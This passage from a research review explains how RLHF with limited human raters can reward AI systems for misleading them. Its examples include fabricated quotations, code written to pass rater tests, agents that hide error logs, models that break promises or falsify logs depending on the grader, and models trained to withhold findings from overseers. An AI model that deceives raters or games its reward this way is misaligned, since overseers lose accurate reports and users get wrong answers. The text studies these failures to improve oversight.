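| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

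Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the evaluators did only a little better than a coin toss before training, and worse than one after training with the task-specific reward model. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted "not sure" as wrong when the output was correct.

Wen and colleagues found that most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the experiment, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs. Less effort did not explain the increase, because readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained reading model fabricated more plausible quotations and statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which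 the wrong programs often passed. One program passed four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100% confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The researchers also trained models on the answer key itself, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and the false-approval rate rose much less.

### A dispute over the training set-up

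Other researchers who set out to build on this result reproduced the simulated part, in which the reward rises but correctness does not. They then found what they consider serious bugs in the code. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The paper's appendix lists the same inputs. Without the story, the reward models could score an argument on how convincing it sounded, but hardly on whether it was correct.

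The model in training also received little of the story, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. The reviewers used GPT-4o to check and estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The starting model chose option B 88.5% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, since roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

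The reviewers then reran the reading experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer model that had room for the whole story. They gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In another run, they kept the newer model and new prompts but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but some of the original effect must have come from the older model or the prompts, and the reviewers did not separate those two causes.

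Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that a real rater can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that withholding the passage simulated that limit. They added that many developers outside the largest laboratories also cut long inputs. The team also said they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They still describe the misleading behavior as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

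The reply is fairly persuasive about the reward model, since a hurried rater is somewhat like a judge who doesn't have the story. It is less persuasive about the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a story would normally let the model read it, and a model that can't read it can improve little except its argument.

This dispute does not change the measurements of people, because the reviewers did not repeat the human part of the study. Whatever produced the wrong answers, evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved 41% to 47% of those written before RLHF and 65% to 70% of those written after it. The claim that an ordinary RLHF pipeline will make a model better at misleading people has weaker support. On the reading task, it rests on a set-up that few developers would choose, and the effect disappeared in the one experiment that anyone corrected. Nobody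 has run a similar test on the programming result.

### Confident wording and missed errors

A change of tone may be enough to hide an error from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots instructions about how to sound. One instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. They were told to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google.

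There was no ready-made key, so the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. After leaving out refusals, they compared their own error rates with those of the crowdworkers:

| Tone of the response | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

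The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the wrong order, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious responses, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. These shares are rough because the two groups did not judge exactly the same set of responses, and Hosking and colleagues concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

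Assertive responses also got higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers can't tell whether people like assertive answers or perceive good answers as assertive. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would learn to associate a confident tone with a high score. The answer "You may leave on 60 days' notice under clause 14" would probably score higher than the same answer with "unless a later amendment changes this" added, although the added clause would have saved the tenant from a mistake.

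When raters had to go through a list of possible errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who never saw the list. So a developer can make labels somewhat more sensitive to errors by asking about errors first, but this doesn't help with errors that raters fail to notice.

### Ordinary fact-checkers and experienced programmers

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people recruited online judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users' prompts was accurate. The participants could search the web and judged about 25 sentences an hour. The answer key consisted of labels from raters the researchers considered high quality, so the study measures how well the participants matched those raters.

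Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. When the same pool of raters returned later with more practice, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the much worse ones for the reading task, because a sentence is shorter than an argument about a 5,000-token story and nobody had trained the model to get false sentences past these raters. An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were false approvals.

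Raters with relevant experience and more time can still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors then reviewed the code. The reviewers came from the pool that produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. AI models still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

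When McAleese and colleagues looked for reasons, they found that the contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the software library that the program used. Some of the bugs were also hard to find. The researchers believe that some people could have beaten the AI models of the time, but OpenAI was using these contractors' labels.

### How false approvals become reward

An average false-approval rate can look tolerable even when raters' errors do a lot of damage in training, because raters approve some kinds of wrong answers more often than others. In an invented example, an assistant answers a large batch of questions about leases. Half of its answers are correct and cautiously worded, and raters approve 65% of them. Another 40% are wrong and cautious, and raters approve 30% of these. The remaining 10% are wrong but confident, with an exact clause number, and raters approve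 70%. The false-approval rate across all the wrong answers is 38%.

Suppose the reward model learns these approval rates perfectly and uses 0.65, 0.30 and 0.70 as its scores. The table uses Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution, where $\beta$ again sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cautious | 50% | 74% | 29% |
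| Wrong, cautious | 40% | 2% | about 0% |
| Wrong, confident | 10% | 24% | 71% |
| All answers that raters approve | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 38% | 67% | 70% |

With β at 0.1, training raises the assistant's accuracy from 50% to 74%. But it removes nearly all the errors that raters could catch, so most of the remaining errors are the kind they miss, and the false-approval rate rises from 38% to 67% even though the raters haven't changed. With β at 0.02, the raters' small preference for confident wrong answers over correct ones (70% approval against 65%) outweighs everything else, and accuracy falls to 29%. Approval rises at every step, so a developer who tracked only approval would choose the least accurate of the three models.

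In this example, the reward model predicts the raters' approval perfectly, so the decline in accuracy comes entirely from the labels. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured came instead from proxies that failed to match their gold model. A gold model that scored answers by these raters' approval rates would also have scored the last column highest. If raters approved only 60% of the confident wrong answers, correct answers would score highest and stronger training would make the assistant more accurate. A developer therefore needs to know whether raters prefer any kind of wrong answer to the right one, and an average over all wrong answers won't show this.

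### Whether help makes raters more accurate

If an AI model can find errors that a rater would miss, it can flag them and let the rater decide. McAleese and colleagues trained such a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. They trained it mostly on programs with inserted bugs, so the people rating its critiques knew of at least one real problem that a good critique should mention. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Contractors who used it also wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone.

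The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to a person and asked for a new judgment. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and there was no answer key to check whether the people who agreed with it were right. Still, the results suggest that first raters often miss errors that people notice when a critique points them out.

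The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than human reviewers did. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone, but more than people working unaided. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also did not train a model on the improved labels to see whether it wrote better code.

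Debate is another form of help. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared this with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The stronger judges reached 75.6% accuracy after a debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. These stronger judges were AI models, so their accuracy doesn't show how well people would do.

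In the Google DeepMind study, people were no more accurate with debate than without help. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance on the sentences their AI fact-checker was least sure about. On the hardest 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. In the debate version, people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This may have failed to help because people ignored both arguments. There was also only one round, so neither side could answer the other. Earlier experiments had found that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not, and these participants could search the web themselves.

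Only one of the nine versions clearly improved accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and their accuracy rose to 73.3%. They improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. When people saw the AI's reasoning together with its verdict, they were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

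The best results came from dividing the work between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of people for the rest. Over the whole set, this was right 89.3% of the time, and 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

Once the raters had more practice, they did just as well without the evidence, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who adopts an assistant because it helped in a trial would have to keep testing it against an answer key, since the same assistant can start to cause errors as the raters improve.

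## What a model learns from raters who see only part of what happened

When an AI model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, much of what it does is hidden from the rater. Someone judging a software installation, for example, may see only a log of messages. More time or an AI critic can help her find an error in the log, but not an error message the log omits. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a model learns under these conditions. Their theory covers events that have already happened but that the rater did not see. *RLHS* (2025) treats raters' mistaken predictions of later consequences as a separate problem.

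### From what happened to what the rater scores

In the theory, a state is the whole situation at one moment, including things nobody sees, such as whether a program is on the disk. As the agent works, it passes through a sequence of states, called a run and written $s$. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the return $G(s)$, which measures how good the run was by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, in this case the log, and two very different runs can produce the same log.

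From a log $o$ the rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which is the probability she gives to each run that might lie behind it. Her belief can be well founded or foolish, as long as the probabilities add up to one. She then values the log at the return she expects on average:

$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

When she compares two logs, her choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as the scores. The raters' choices in the tenant's case followed it too, with their beliefs about landlords as the scores.

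A developer who uses standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. The developer fits a score $r(s)$ to each run so that differences in score predict the rater's choices. With unlimited labels, the developer would know exactly how often she picks each log over each other log. Each of these frequencies corresponds to one difference in score. The fitted scores must therefore differ by exactly as much as the rater's values do, which gives

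$$r(s) = V(O(s)) + \text{constant}$$

Lang and colleagues call $V(O(s))$ the observation return, $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$. Two runs that leave the same log get the same score, whatever happened in them.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of the runs that a policy $\pi$ produces, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ their average observation return. The rater wants $J$ as high as possible, but reinforcement learning on the fitted scores maximizes $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, which measures how good the policy's behavior looks to her. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

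### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run can look better or worse than it was. If it looks better, its overestimation error is $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. If it looks worse, its underestimation error is $G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$. Each error is zero in the opposite case. Writing $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, we have

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

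Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In one, deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also looks better overall. Their definition of deception does not require intent, only that the policy systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth.

Overjustification means that the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but is worse overall. Giving raters a more accurate picture is usually good, so it counts as a failure only when the policy gives up real value to do it. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who meets her adviser for one hour a week. She could report on her work in 15 minutes, but she spends the whole hour on the details and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

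Their main theorem compares a truly best policy with the one that training selects. It has three conditions:

- Each state always produces the same observation.
- The truly best policy does not maximize $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
- The selected policy maximizes $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not $J$.

The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. By the equation above, the selected policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. This means that its $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the rater's net overestimation must grow by at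 least as much as the true return falls.

The equation holds whatever made the scores wrong, including raters' preference for confident wording. Because the theorem is so general, a developer can't use it to predict how often a bad policy will win. If raters' beliefs are accurate enough, the best policy also looks best and the theorem does not apply.

### An installation that may fail

An illustrative example, simpler than those in the paper, shows how this works. An agent can try to install a program, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The outcomes have these values for the rater:

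- A success is worth 5.
- A failure that appears in the log is worth −3.
- A failure that the agent hides by suppressing the error message is worth −4.
- Not trying is worth 0.

When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability 0.25 to a hidden failure and 0.75 to the agent having tried nothing. She therefore values an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

Honest logging is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.0 on average, and it also looks like 1.0 to the rater because the log shows what happened. Suppressing errors is worth only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5. But the rater sees a success in half of these runs and an empty log in the other half, so to her it looks like 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.0. Training therefore favors suppressing errors. This is called deceptive inflation, because half of the runs are hidden failures that look 3 points better than they are, which makes the average overestimation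 error 1.5.

The same thing happens in individual labels. Given a log with a visible failure (−3) and an empty log (−1), the rater picks the empty log 88 times in 100. If she knew that the installation behind the empty log had also failed, she would pick the log with the visible failure 73 times in 100.

A more suspicious rater would help in this case. If she assigns probability $q$ to a hidden failure, she values an empty log at $-4q$. Once $q$ exceeds 0.75, she rates an empty log below a visible failure, so training favors honest logging.

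The KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out, also affects what the agent does. Suppose that before training the agent suppresses errors in one run in 1,000 and logs honestly in the rest. If suppressing errors scores 1.0 higher on average, then by the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues give, training raises the share of runs with suppressed errors to about 0.7% when $\beta$ is 0.5, but to about 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

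Suspicion can also do harm. The table adds a harder installation that succeeds only one time in ten, so the best course is not to try it.

| Success rate | What the agent does | Average worth | Looks like, if suspicion is 0.25 | Looks like, if suspicion is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Logs honestly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | Suppresses errors | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | Does nothing | 0 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
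| 10% | Logs honestly | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 10% | Suppresses errors | −3.1 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| 10% | Does nothing | 0 | −1.0 | −3.6 |

With the harder installation, honest logging looks best to a very suspicious rater. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing nothing would look like a cover-up. This is overjustification, and the rater loses 2.2 points on average. The best policy here is to do nothing, but no level of suspicion would lead training to it. Suppressing errors always looks better, since it leaves the same empty log when the installation fails and sometimes produces a success.

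Lang and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can hide errors by adding a few characters to its command. When they trained such an agent on a simulated rater's choices, it switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

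The other example involves NumPy, a software package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. If the rater doubts that the absence of errors means success, the agent learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. If she is too ready to assume success, the agent learns to skip the installation. The results again matched the calculation, except in four settings where the theory predicted that the agent would skip the installation but it produced the long log.

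### What a developer can recover from the labels

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because the developer treats the rater as someone who saw the whole run. If the developer knew what the rater believed had happened given each log, they could use her labels to infer the value $V$ she assigns to each log, up to a constant. They could then look for returns $G$ that produce those values, but there are often many.

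In the installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. From her labels, a developer can work out that the two kinds of success are worth 5 on average, but not what each is worth. Both are actually worth 5, but she would give the same labels if a success with errors suppressed were worth 15 and an ordinary success −5. A developer who settled on those numbers would calculate that suppressing errors is worth 5.5 on average and honest logging −4, and would train the agent to suppress errors.

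Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited labels, together with full knowledge of the rater's beliefs, determine the return function up to a constant and an element of the set

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whichever log she sees, and $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that can come from giving each state a reward and adding the rewards up. The researchers call the overlap the ambiguity. More labels cannot reduce it, because return functions that differ only by a change in this overlap predict the same choices.

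The developer can resolve the ambiguity even when the rater is unsure what a log means. In the NumPy example, the rater cannot tell a silent success from a skipped installation. A run that skips NumPy passes only through states whose contribution can be worked out from the labels on runs with unmistakable logs, so the developer can calculate the value of skipping. The developer can then use that value and the average value of the ambiguous log to work out the value of a silent success.

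The researchers tested this in four small cases, using a simulated rater whose beliefs the learning program knew exactly.

| Installation and success rate | Rater's belief about an uninformative log | Policy from standard RLHF | Policy with beliefs modeled | Did modeling beliefs give the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | No |
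| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Install with honest logging | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skip NumPy | Install with default logging | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install with a long log | Install with default logging | Yes |

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while modeling the raters' beliefs found it in three. The labels left the return function ambiguous in both CUDA cases. Modeling beliefs failed in one of them, and the researchers attributed its success in the other to luck, so only the two NumPy cases are clean successes. Each case had only 28 distinct pairs of runs, and the program learned from exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of labels, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a language model.

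Modeling raters' beliefs can produce a worse policy than standard RLHF does. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some of the return functions that fit every label lead to such a policy. A developer would need more than the labels to choose among the functions that fit, or would have to act cautiously while several remain possible.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Nobody has a table of a real rater's beliefs about every possible run behind every possible log, and these beliefs would differ between raters. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. But the possible error becomes much larger when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish one return function from another. Li and colleagues object that belief states specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended agent tasks.

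*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the assumption somewhat more realistic. In its theory, a rater thinks in features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and estimates how strongly each one is present, rather than imagining whole runs. The developer then attributes her feedback to what she believed she saw. When raters approved of the simulated robotic hand that was only in front of the ball, the developer would infer that they value grasping and would reward grasping from then on.

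The developer could use a broader model of the rater's beliefs instead of an exact one, as long as it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building it from a capable AI model. The developer would give the AI only what the rater saw and train a simple scoring function on the AI's internal activations to match the rater's feedback. The same function would then score the activations the AI produces when it reads the full record of the run. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the reward model may read the full record during training while the rater judges only the log.

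This works only if the AI interprets the log much as the rater does. If the AI is better at spotting trouble, the researchers suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they ran no experiments. Raters would also have to notice each kind of fault at least sometimes. If no log ever made a rater suspect a hidden failure, the AI could not learn from her labels that she minds hidden failures.

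The theory also assumes that raters calculate an average return and then make only random errors, which become rarer as the difference in value grows. Lang and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the theory predicts. The assumption matters most when a developer tries to infer returns from labels. If a rater simply dislikes long logs, a developer who uses the wrong formula for her choices could mistake that dislike for a judgment about the installation.

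Lang and colleagues also assume that the observation depends only on the state, and not directly on the agent's actions. An agent that writes its own report breaks this assumption, because it could state that the installation worked even if it failed. Their analysis leaves out such cases, including their own example of a system that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that they are gaining value while they are losing it. Leaving them out is a serious limitation for chat assistants, because nearly everything a rater sees of their work is text that the policy wrote. A developer could count the text as part of the state, but would then have to know how far the rater trusts each statement in it.

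Finally, the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. If a rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ would equal $J$. In the installation example, she would know that the agent always tries to install the program and suppresses errors, so she would read every empty log as a hidden failure, value it at −4, and rate the policy at its true value of 0.5. Real raters could become more accurate by learning how the agent usually behaves.

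Developers can also reduce the problem without modeling raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining cheap judgments of partial observations with a smaller number of expensive judgments of full ones. In the installation example, developers would pay some raters to check the computer itself.

### What raters believe the model can do

Raters may also have to guess how well the model will perform after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* starts with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who assumes that the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car is slightly unsteady, it may learn from her label to take the short road and then drive off the cliff.

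In the theory, the rater imagines a policy that the model will follow. She scores each action in a clip by how much better it is than that policy's average behavior, assuming the model follows the policy afterwards. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the sum of these scores. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky action leads to a choice that either gains or loses 10. A rater who believes the model will choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 8, but the action is actually worth −2 if the trained model chooses correctly only 40% of the time.

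The researchers prove a limit on the damage. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy that training on the same clips could produce. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the limit is 100 times $\delta$, so even a small misjudgment could be costly. The proof also assumes single-step clips, labels without random error, and a policy that follows every label.

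In a simulation, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 on average with a simulated rater who knew this, and −8.45 with one who assumed it made no random moves. But when 10% were random, it scored higher with the rater who wrongly assumed none were (3.11 against 1.47). The agent did best with a rater who knew the true share at three of the four levels of randomness, although the advantage was small at 30%.

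The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect people's labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 participants, mainly for failing quality checks, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

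The researchers suggest that developers tell raters about a model's known limitations and show them recordings of the latest policy as training proceeds. This could also help with hidden failures, because a rater who has learned that the agent often suppresses errors will be more suspicious of an empty log.

### Asking the model what it knows

If the agent's internal activations contain the information that an installation failed, a rater who could get an honest answer from the model would not have to guess. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting such answers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera may look excellent to them,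 but the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly.

The researchers consider training a "reporter", an additional part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they cannot judge. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator reports what the predictor's computations represent, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If asked about a hidden installation failure, the direct translator would say that the installation failed, while the human simulator would say that the agent had probably tried nothing.

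Both reporters answer correctly whenever people can judge correctly, so labels from those cases cannot distinguish them. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces people's mistakes. The false-approval rates measured in experiments suggest that it would also fit real raters' labels better. As with the return function, collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve the problem.

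In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach based on formal explanations of a model's behavior, but the researchers did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

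*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about the measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining. Such training could still happen to produce an honest model, and the proof does not cover methods that use information other than behavior, such as the model's internal activations.

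Some evidence suggests that training can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects evaluators to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning process. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. The early version broke an explicit promise in 24% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and in 40% when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. The late version broke the promise in 9% of cases under the first belief, and the gap between its two rates was much larger than the early version's. The same pattern appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify a log. These results show that the late version's answers could change with its beliefs about the grader,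 but not that it simulates a person's conclusions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this sensitivity. The developers train the model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is. In deployment, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the answer, hoping to draw on knowledge that ordinary evaluators could not check.

Researchers also need models on which to test such methods. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argues that existing test models fall short. Finke trains new ones to look for security flaws in code but withhold what they find when the overseer appears not to know the answer. A useful test model must also resist attempts to extract the answer and be able to find flaws that the overseer cannot. Finke's strongest model resists such attempts substantially better than earlier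 models did, while still withholding its findings and detecting flaws that the overseer cannot.

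## Judging before and after the consequences are known

In the installation example, the missing information already existed. A rater judging lease advice has to predict what the landlord will do, and that advice may influence her prediction.

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by a group at Princeton University, proposes addressing this problem by showing evaluators a plausible simulated consequence before asking for their judgment. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and was published in the Findings of ACL 2026.

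### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory divides time into two phases. The user first talks with the AI, up to time $k$, and then acts on what she has learned for $N$ more steps. Each step has a reward $r$ that depends on the state of the world $s$, her action $a$ and her own preferences $\theta$. The hindsight value of what happened is the sum

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

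where $\gamma$ again gives later rewards less weight. For the tenant, this sum might include the deposit, the cost of moving and the rent on her next home.

Before she acts, an evaluator can only estimate the sum. Let $EU(s, z)$ be its average when the world is in state $s$ and the user is in state of mind $z$, which includes her beliefs. The foresight value is

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

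where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what she believes about the world after the conversation. The expected hindsight value uses a world model instead, meaning a model that predicts what happens:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The formulas differ only in where $s$ comes from. Both include her state of mind in $EU$ because it affects what she does, which good advice is supposed to change. In the foresight value, her state of mind also determines what kind of landlord she imagines. An assistant that convinces her the landlord is honest raises the foresight value without changing him.

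An invented example shows how this affects training. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop has one whose resolution is not listed. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it does not, and not buying it is worth 0. Suppose that 30% of such televisions have 8K, and that the world model estimates this correctly.

| The chatbot's reply | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
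|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | 95% | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| "The resolution isn't listed" | 30% | Walks away | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight feedback favors the false claim by 0.9, and more convincing wording would raise that claim's value further. Training on simulated outcomes favors the honest reply by 0.4. Wording can't change the simulated television because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. The false claim still persuades the customer to buy, but seven times in ten she then learns that her television lacks 8K.

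The researchers describe the problem with foresight as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. Their remedy works only if the world model's predictions do not depend on the output. When the world model is a language model, they suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

### What a longer view guarantees

An evaluator who sees $N$ steps of consequences still misses everything after them. If each reward lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, the later steps can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

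$$\varepsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

The main theorem puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that the evaluator prefers one history to another lies between

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R - \varepsilon_N)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R + \varepsilon_N)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta R$ is the difference in return between the two histories. Here $\beta$ measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

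Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $N$ is 0, which the researchers equate with ordinary RLHF, the margin is 18. After 10 steps it is 6.3, still wide enough to allow almost any pattern of choices, but after 50 it is only 0.09. With enough steps, the evaluator's choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw the whole future.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, later rewards count for less, both histories start from the same information, and the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The January 2025 version of *RLHS* also assumes that she accurately judges all rewards received so far.

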